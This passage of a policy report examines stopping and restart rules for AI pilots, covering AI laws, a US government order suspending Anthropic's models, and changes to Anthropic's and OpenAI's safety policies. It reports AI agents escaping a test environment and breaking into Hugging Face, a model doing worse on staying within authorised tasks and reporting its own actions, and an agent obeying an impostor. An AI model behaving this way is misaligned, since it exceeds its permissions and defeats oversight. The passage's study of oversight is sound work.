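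An adviser may have much less influence outside drug trials. Utah's medical licensing board, for example, could not persuade the state to suspend Doctronic's prescription pilot. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it now meets regularly with a working group of the board to discuss proposals. This lets the board give its views before a pilot launches, but the board still has no vote.

A city could cheaply set up a committee of three outsiders, perhaps a welfare adviser, a statistician and someone from a tenants' group, to examine the results after every 400 reviewed conversations. The project team would still need to see the errors in order to fix them. The FDA doubts that a committee is practical when a trial enrols people quickly and follows them only briefly, and suggests planned pauses or an independent monitor instead. For a twelve-week pilot, one statistician who can call the other two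 members at short notice may work better than scheduled meetings.

The city also has no regulator like the FDA that would notice if it ignored the committee's advice. It should therefore either let the committee impose a pause or promise to publish its reasons within two days whenever it rejects a recommendation to pause.

### What the law allows a regulator to do

A regulator can stop a deployer that refuses to stop, and it can notice when the same fault appears at several companies. But it often gets its information from the company it may have to stop. In California, for example, Cruise failed to tell officials that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

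Few laws written for AI give a regulator this power. Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies from several countries and found binding provisions on stopping in only seven: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law on AI, two measures each from China and South Korea, and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and one of the South Korean measures apply to a system in operation. The others mainly stop a service or a particular use of it. None of the forty specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

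The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, so it doesn't count the power California used to bar Waymo from freeways. A deployer in medicine, transport or banking may face a regulator with more power than the survey suggests.

The EU AI Act gives the power to interrupt a running high-risk system mainly to companies. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Under Article 26(5), if the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

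The deployer thus has a duty to stop, but it also judges when that duty applies, relying on instructions written by the provider. No public authority can stop the system directly. An authority that finds a risk can order corrections, a withdrawal or a recall, which may include disabling the system, but the company has up to 15 working days to comply. Articles 14 and 26 follow the postponed timetable for high-risk systems, with start dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

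Article 60 also deals with trials, covering tests of certain high-risk systems on real people before the systems go on the market. The provider needs the national authority's approval for its test plan. Participants must normally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. After a serious incident, the provider must reduce the danger immediately. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test. Article 76 lets the authority itself suspend or end the test, or require changes. Both articles seem to have kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

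These articles are the closest EU law comes to a stopping rule for pilots. But they rely on the Act's narrow definition of a serious incident and contain no rate trigger. A chatbot that only answers questions may also fall outside the high-risk category.

Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, allocates the duties more plainly. Under Article 12, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, while deployers and users must record and report it. State agencies can order a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. Article 35 also covers systems that were already running when the law took effect. For the first 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, the authority can have them suspended for a risk of serious harm, even before any incident. Perez considers this the most complete allocation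 of stopping duties in any national law surveyed, but the law has no restart condition either.

The power to stop can be shared too widely. Under South Korea's provision, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The law doesn't determine which agency should act first, so in an emergency each could wait for another.

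### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States stopped two AI systems, although it has no federal law on stopping them. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that diverted risky requests to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos.

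On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

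The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's filters, essentially by asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new models.

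Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and the government may have known something it could not publish. Outsiders can't tell whether this was a false halt, because nobody had said beforehand what kind of bypass would justify withdrawing a model.

The order clearly supplied two of the seven parts of a stopping rule, an action and a decision holder. The restart condition emerged later. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass, the government validated it, and access returned in stages. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

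The episode shows how quickly a government can act, since the models went offline without any long investigation or hearing. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because the operator had no narrower way to shut the models off. A deployer should decide before launch which parts of its system it may need to turn off separately, for instance by region, type of user or function.

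Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Perez proposes that an emergency order state its reasons, expire after a short period unless officials renew it, and specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them.

If officials worry that a published trigger would tell attackers what to look for, they could keep the technique secret and publish only the standard. For example, they could say that they will suspend a model if a bypass gives an ordinary user dangerous abilities that no other public model provides. Had such a standard been published, Anthropic and the government would have been arguing about whether the evidence met it.

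The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives that July, would fill part of the gap. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down its system after a defined incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. The bill has not become law, and it sets no time limit for the order and no condition for restarting the system.

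### The people exposed

The people a system can harm are sometimes the first to notice a problem and the only ones able to act in time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Few people have a security team. Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses, and Waymo refused. Under the EU AI Act, a person can complain to the national authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

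Letting every resident switch off the city's chatbot would still be unwise. A resident who sees an error in their own conversation cannot know whether it is typical, and a single prankster could close the service for everybody.

People who share the power to stop a pilot may also fail to use it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Such cases seem to be unusual, since research on public conflicts has found that at least one bystander intervenes in nine out of ten. But a deployer shouldn't assume that someone will stop a pilot just because everyone present is allowed to.

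The city could safely let residents stop the system for themselves, a smaller power that patients in Utah's prescription pilots already have. It could treat each request to stop that mentions a wrong answer as a complaint, which would start the two-hour check described earlier.

### Many may pause, few may restart

A deployer doesn't have to choose only one of these holders, because pausing and restarting require different strengths. A pause depends on speed and closeness to the harm. A restart can wait for someone who has seen all the evidence. The city could divide the powers like this:

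| Holder | May pause | May restart |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes, at the eighth confirmed error in a week or after any leaked file | No |
| Any caseworker | Yes, after seeing a serious harm | No |
| A resident | Only for their own conversation | Only for their own conversation |
| The independent committee | Yes | No, but it gives written advice first |
| The head of the benefits office | Yes | Yes, after reading that advice |
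| The project's manager | Yes | No |

Utah already does something similar. In Doctronic's pilot there, pharmacists and patients can send a single refill to a physician, but the pilot can't move to a phase with less checking until the state's AI office approves. A California bill that failed in 2026 would have applied the idea to companion chatbots. If a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The bill separated the power to pause from the power to resume, but the moderator could have been the company's own employee, so the decision to resume would not necessarily have been independent.

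Several holders can catch faults that one would miss. If six holders each have an independent one-in-two chance of noticing a fault, the chance that all six miss it is 1 in 64. But if all six rely on the same weekly report, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the extra holders will add little. The city should therefore choose people who see different evidence, such as transcripts, telephone calls and complaints.

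Letting more people pause the system also leads to more false halts. Suppose each person would mistakenly pause a sound chatbot once in 50 weeks. Over a twelve-week pilot, one person has about a 22% chance of causing at least one false halt, while six people have about a 77% chance and would cause 1.4 on average. With six people, residents would lose the chatbot for about three of the pilot's 84 days if each halt lasted two days, and for about 20 if each lasted two weeks. Letting many people pause the system is therefore reasonable only if the few who can restart it work quickly.

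Officials may have little reason to restart a paused chatbot quickly. An official who restarts it will take the blame if it fails again, while one who leaves it off will hear few complaints from residents waiting longer on the telephone. The city can set a deadline, such as two working days, by which the head of the benefits office must restart the chatbot, extend the pause for a stated reason or end the pilot. If the head misses the deadline, the decision should pass to a named superior. The chatbot should not restart automatically, because the team could then get its way by waiting.

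The escalator case is a reason to give one person the duty to decide whether to stop, as well as the power to stop. Every caseworker may pause the chatbot, but each day one named person should have to check the count and record a decision, even if it is to continue.

An agent also needs a way to verify who is entitled to stop it. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had merely changed a display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Stop commands should therefore go through a channel that verifies the sender and that the agent cannot alter. They should also do nothing except stop the system, so that an impostor who gets through can interrupt the service but not destroy anything.

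The authority to stop a pilot is of little use if someone else controls the equipment. The city may run the website while the supplier runs the model and a third company runs the servers. Under the EU AI Act, a city that puts its own name on a supplier's high-risk system can legally become the system's provider, even though the supplier still operates the model. The contracts should therefore require each company to stop its part within a stated time of the city's request and to confirm that it has stopped.

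Pausing a system that sorts emergency calls can itself hurt someone, so only a shift supervisor should be able to switch off the whole system, after confirming that enough people are ready to answer calls. Any call handler should still be able to take over a single call immediately.

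## Do stopping rules hold under pressure?

Giving several people the power to pause a pilot helps only if the rule they apply stays the same. A team that wants to continue can get around a written rule by changing the threshold after launch, reclassifying incidents so that fewer count, persuading the decision holder to override the rule, or restarting the system without fixing the fault.

### Four ways round a written rule

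Suppose the city's chatbot averages eight serious errors in each Friday's 400 conversations, and eight is the limit that triggers a halt. The pilot would then halt in about 55% of weeks. Raising the limit to ten would reduce that to about 28%. Keeping the limit at eight but not counting a quarter of the errors, perhaps because residents had phrased their questions badly, would reduce it to about 25%. Reclassifying a few errors can therefore weaken the rule as much as raising the limit, without any change to the written rule.

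The clearest case of an overridden stopping rule comes from spaceflight. In July 1985, after finding damage to the rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's boosters, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager responsible for the boosters waived it for six flights in a row. On the next flight, in January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission later found that senior officials responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers. The six safe flights were weak evidence that the seals would hold, because at 95% confidence they rule out only failure rates above about 39%.

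Overriding a stopping rule is sometimes sound. The committee monitoring the CAST heart trial took no action when early deaths crossed its stopping boundary, and a later check of the records weakened the evidence from those deaths.

There is less evidence about restarts without a fix, partly because operators usually change something before restarting. Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones again after a software repair, but the repair may have removed most of the fault. Nobody seems to have measured how often halted AI systems restart with the original fault unfixed.

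The best record of changed thresholds comes from AI developers, which publish successive versions of their safety policies. These policies cover the training and release of new models rather than pilots, but they also commit developers to stop if certain evidence appears.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its safety procedures. If a model triggered a warning test before the next level of safeguards was ready, the company would pause training and investigate. It could resume only after correcting an overcautious test or putting the safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

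Anthropic could envisage loosening these restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote rejected the argument that a dangerous model would be acceptable because other companies' models were dangerous too. Later versions changed both the promise and the exception:

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What it would do about less careful rivals |
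|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its models outran its safeguards | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| May 2025 | When a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, until that security was ready | Possibly lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without them |
| February 2026 | When it had a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all rivals with such models had strong safeguards | Make no promise to delay |

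Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, that the broad exception for rivals dates from the second version, in October 2024.

Anthropic also relaxed several requirements at about the time they began to constrain it. According to its published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished one round of tests three days late in the first year. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, which were meant to protect its models from theft. That month it also excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves those safeguards had to stop. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for states.

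In the clearest example, Anthropic said on 10 February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Reaching that threshold would have triggered extra duties. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped it and kept only a higher threshold, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

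The timing doesn't prove that commercial pressure caused these changes. Tests improve, and a policy that could never change would keep its early mistakes. Anthropic also made some parts stricter. In April 2026, for example, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, request external reviews of its risk reports. But a company hasn't really committed to a requirement that it can relax just when the requirement starts to constrain it.

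### The company's reasons and its critics

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies its changes mainly by competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", which means it weakened its promise to pause before anyone had tested it.

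Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons, including that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. The company also said that one developer might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

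Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replying on the forum LessWrong said that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on what other companies did.

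The critic is right about the impression Anthropic gave. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a British government initiative, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Karnofsky is right that the policy contained exceptions, although the 2023 exception was far narrower than the later one. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

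Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. A threshold that triggers a costly pause gives a company a reason not to admit that it has crossed it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather it were honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. This is a good defence of the company's honesty, but in making it they concede that the original rule would probably have failed.

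The new version contains no promise to delay when Anthropic is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak, which is the situation the company fears. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must explain its reasoning, and its board and the trust must approve. In April 2026 the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, but it could do that without any policy.

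### OpenAI's halt clause

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI would continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), bases the halt on what a model can do. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or AI self-improvement, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Specifying safeguards is easier than building them, but another passage also requires sufficient safeguards during development.

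OpenAI's policy, too, lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A group of senior staff recommends what to do about each model, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders might never learn that leadership rejected the advice, because it is internal.

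The public disputes so far have been about classification. In February 2026, critics said OpenAI had skipped required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI's framework gives some support to both sides, because long-range autonomy appears in its description of the risk but not in the adjacent list of required safeguards.

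The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Several experts told Nolan that at least one of the models seemed to have reached the Critical level. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought this was arguable, because one test for that level requires a model to find exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the exploits used in the break-in would qualify. OpenAI did not say whether the models were Critical and promised a technical report after its review.

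### Rule or fresh judgment?

By then OpenAI had already paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided case by case which work could resume. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be Critical. On 18 August it announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

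The written threshold mattered, because OpenAI cited Astra's possible Critical status as one of two reasons for slowing down. But the framework did not determine the length or scope of the pause. Read literally, it required OpenAI to halt all further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards. OpenAI said only that Astra might be Critical, and it continued the Astra work that met its new security requirements. Writing those requirements may have satisfied the halt clause, but OpenAI did not say so.

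Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause.

The 30-minute limit for clearing alerts, which OpenAI also adopted in August, is much more specific. But it requires staff to pause only the training run or test in question, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company therefore seems to have made a new decision, rather than followed this rule, when it paused training of its latest models in September after a model escaped containment.

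On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model fell short on safety. It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and reported its own actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). OpenAI does not seem to have published a pass mark, if it set one in advance.

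A rule against releasing any model that does worse than its predecessor on those tests would have given the same result. But such a rule depends on having a good predecessor. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

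Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve the model but that no private company should make this decision. Some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and companies further behind have even more reason to ignore safety concerns. OpenAI nevertheless shelved the model the day before its developer conference. Its executives can evidently stop under commercial pressure without a published rule requiring it, but nobody outside the company can predict whether they will do so again.

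### What a halt costs

People who resist a halt may be right about its drawbacks. OpenAI said that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. A halt can also harm people's health when it interrupts something the public needs.

On 13 April 2021, two American health agencies, the FDA and the CDC, recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine. Six women had developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot after vaccination, and one had died. About 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, so the known rate was less than one in a million. The agencies had not published a number of clots that would trigger a pause, so the decision was a judgment made at the time.

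During the ten-day pause, the agencies told doctors how to recognise the condition and warned them that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make it worse. The CDC's count rose to 15 cases, all in women. The CDC's advisers reviewed the figures in a public meeting and recommended resuming vaccination. They estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would lead to about seven such clots and prevent about 300 hospital admissions for Covid. Use of the vaccine resumed with a warning.

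In a Kaiser Family Foundation survey later that month, fewer than half of American adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with about seven in ten for each of its two rivals. About one in five unvaccinated adults said the news had changed their minds about getting a Covid vaccine.

The effect on actual vaccinations is harder to determine. Daily doses in the United States peaked around the time of the pause and then fell. But many of the people most eager to be vaccinated had already had their first dose, and a factory error had cut supplies of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, so a simple before-and-after comparison could overstate the pause's effect.

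The clots were a real danger. In May 2022, after 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another one. Some of the low trust in April 2021 was therefore a reasonable response to the clots rather than an effect of the pause. To measure the pause's effect on trust, one would have to know how people would have reacted if the agencies had continued vaccinating and the same cases had become public later.

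### What makes a rule harder to evade

Public registration means filing the rule, with its date, somewhere the project team cannot alter it. Medical researchers have tested registration, though mainly for the outcomes a trial plans to measure. Among the large American heart disease trials that Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined, 17 of the 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, after registration had become standard. Other research practices may have changed too. Registration works only if somebody checks the results against the plan. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes correctly.

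When an organisation dates and explains each amendment to its rules, people can see that a threshold has changed. Anthropic publishes old versions of its safety framework and explains its changes, so outsiders can trace each relaxation. This exposed the company to criticism but didn't prevent the changes. A Californian law in force since January 2026 allows the largest AI developers to weaken their safety frameworks, but requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

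The city could go further by letting stricter limits take effect at once but postponing looser ones until the next pilot. If a limit of eight errors a week proved too strict, the team would record why and use a higher one next time. Only the independent committee could approve an exception, for example to correct an arithmetic mistake. The rule would stop the team from relaxing a limit just as the chatbot approached it, but nobody seems to have tested the idea.

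Permit and contract terms let someone outside the project enforce a stopping rule. California's regulator could bar Waymo from freeways because the company needed the regulator's permits. In Utah, the contract with Doctronic contained no threshold for the state to enforce. These two cases don't show how often such terms work.

AI developers' promises to pause may also go beyond what the law requires. In 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on its obligations under Californian and European law, and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those obligations.

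Outside access to incident data makes it harder for a team to reclassify incidents. New York's auditors could challenge the MyCity chatbot's reported accuracy because they could recalculate it. The third version of Anthropic's policy required outside review only when a risk report covered a highly capable model and the company had removed important information from the public version. Williams and Freund say that in other cases Anthropic is "grading its own homework". The city should give its committee the conversations that the team decided not to count as errors, because a weekly total would leave them out.

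Written restart conditions address the fourth failure. The European guideline for first-in-human drug trials allows a quick restart only on conditions that researchers set beforehand. OpenAI required each type of paused research to meet new security standards before resuming, but it wrote those standards after the halt and itself decided whether the work met them. No study seems to have compared halted AI systems that had restart conditions with those that did not. Even without that evidence, setting conditions before launch makes it harder for a team to tailor them to whatever repair it has managed to make.
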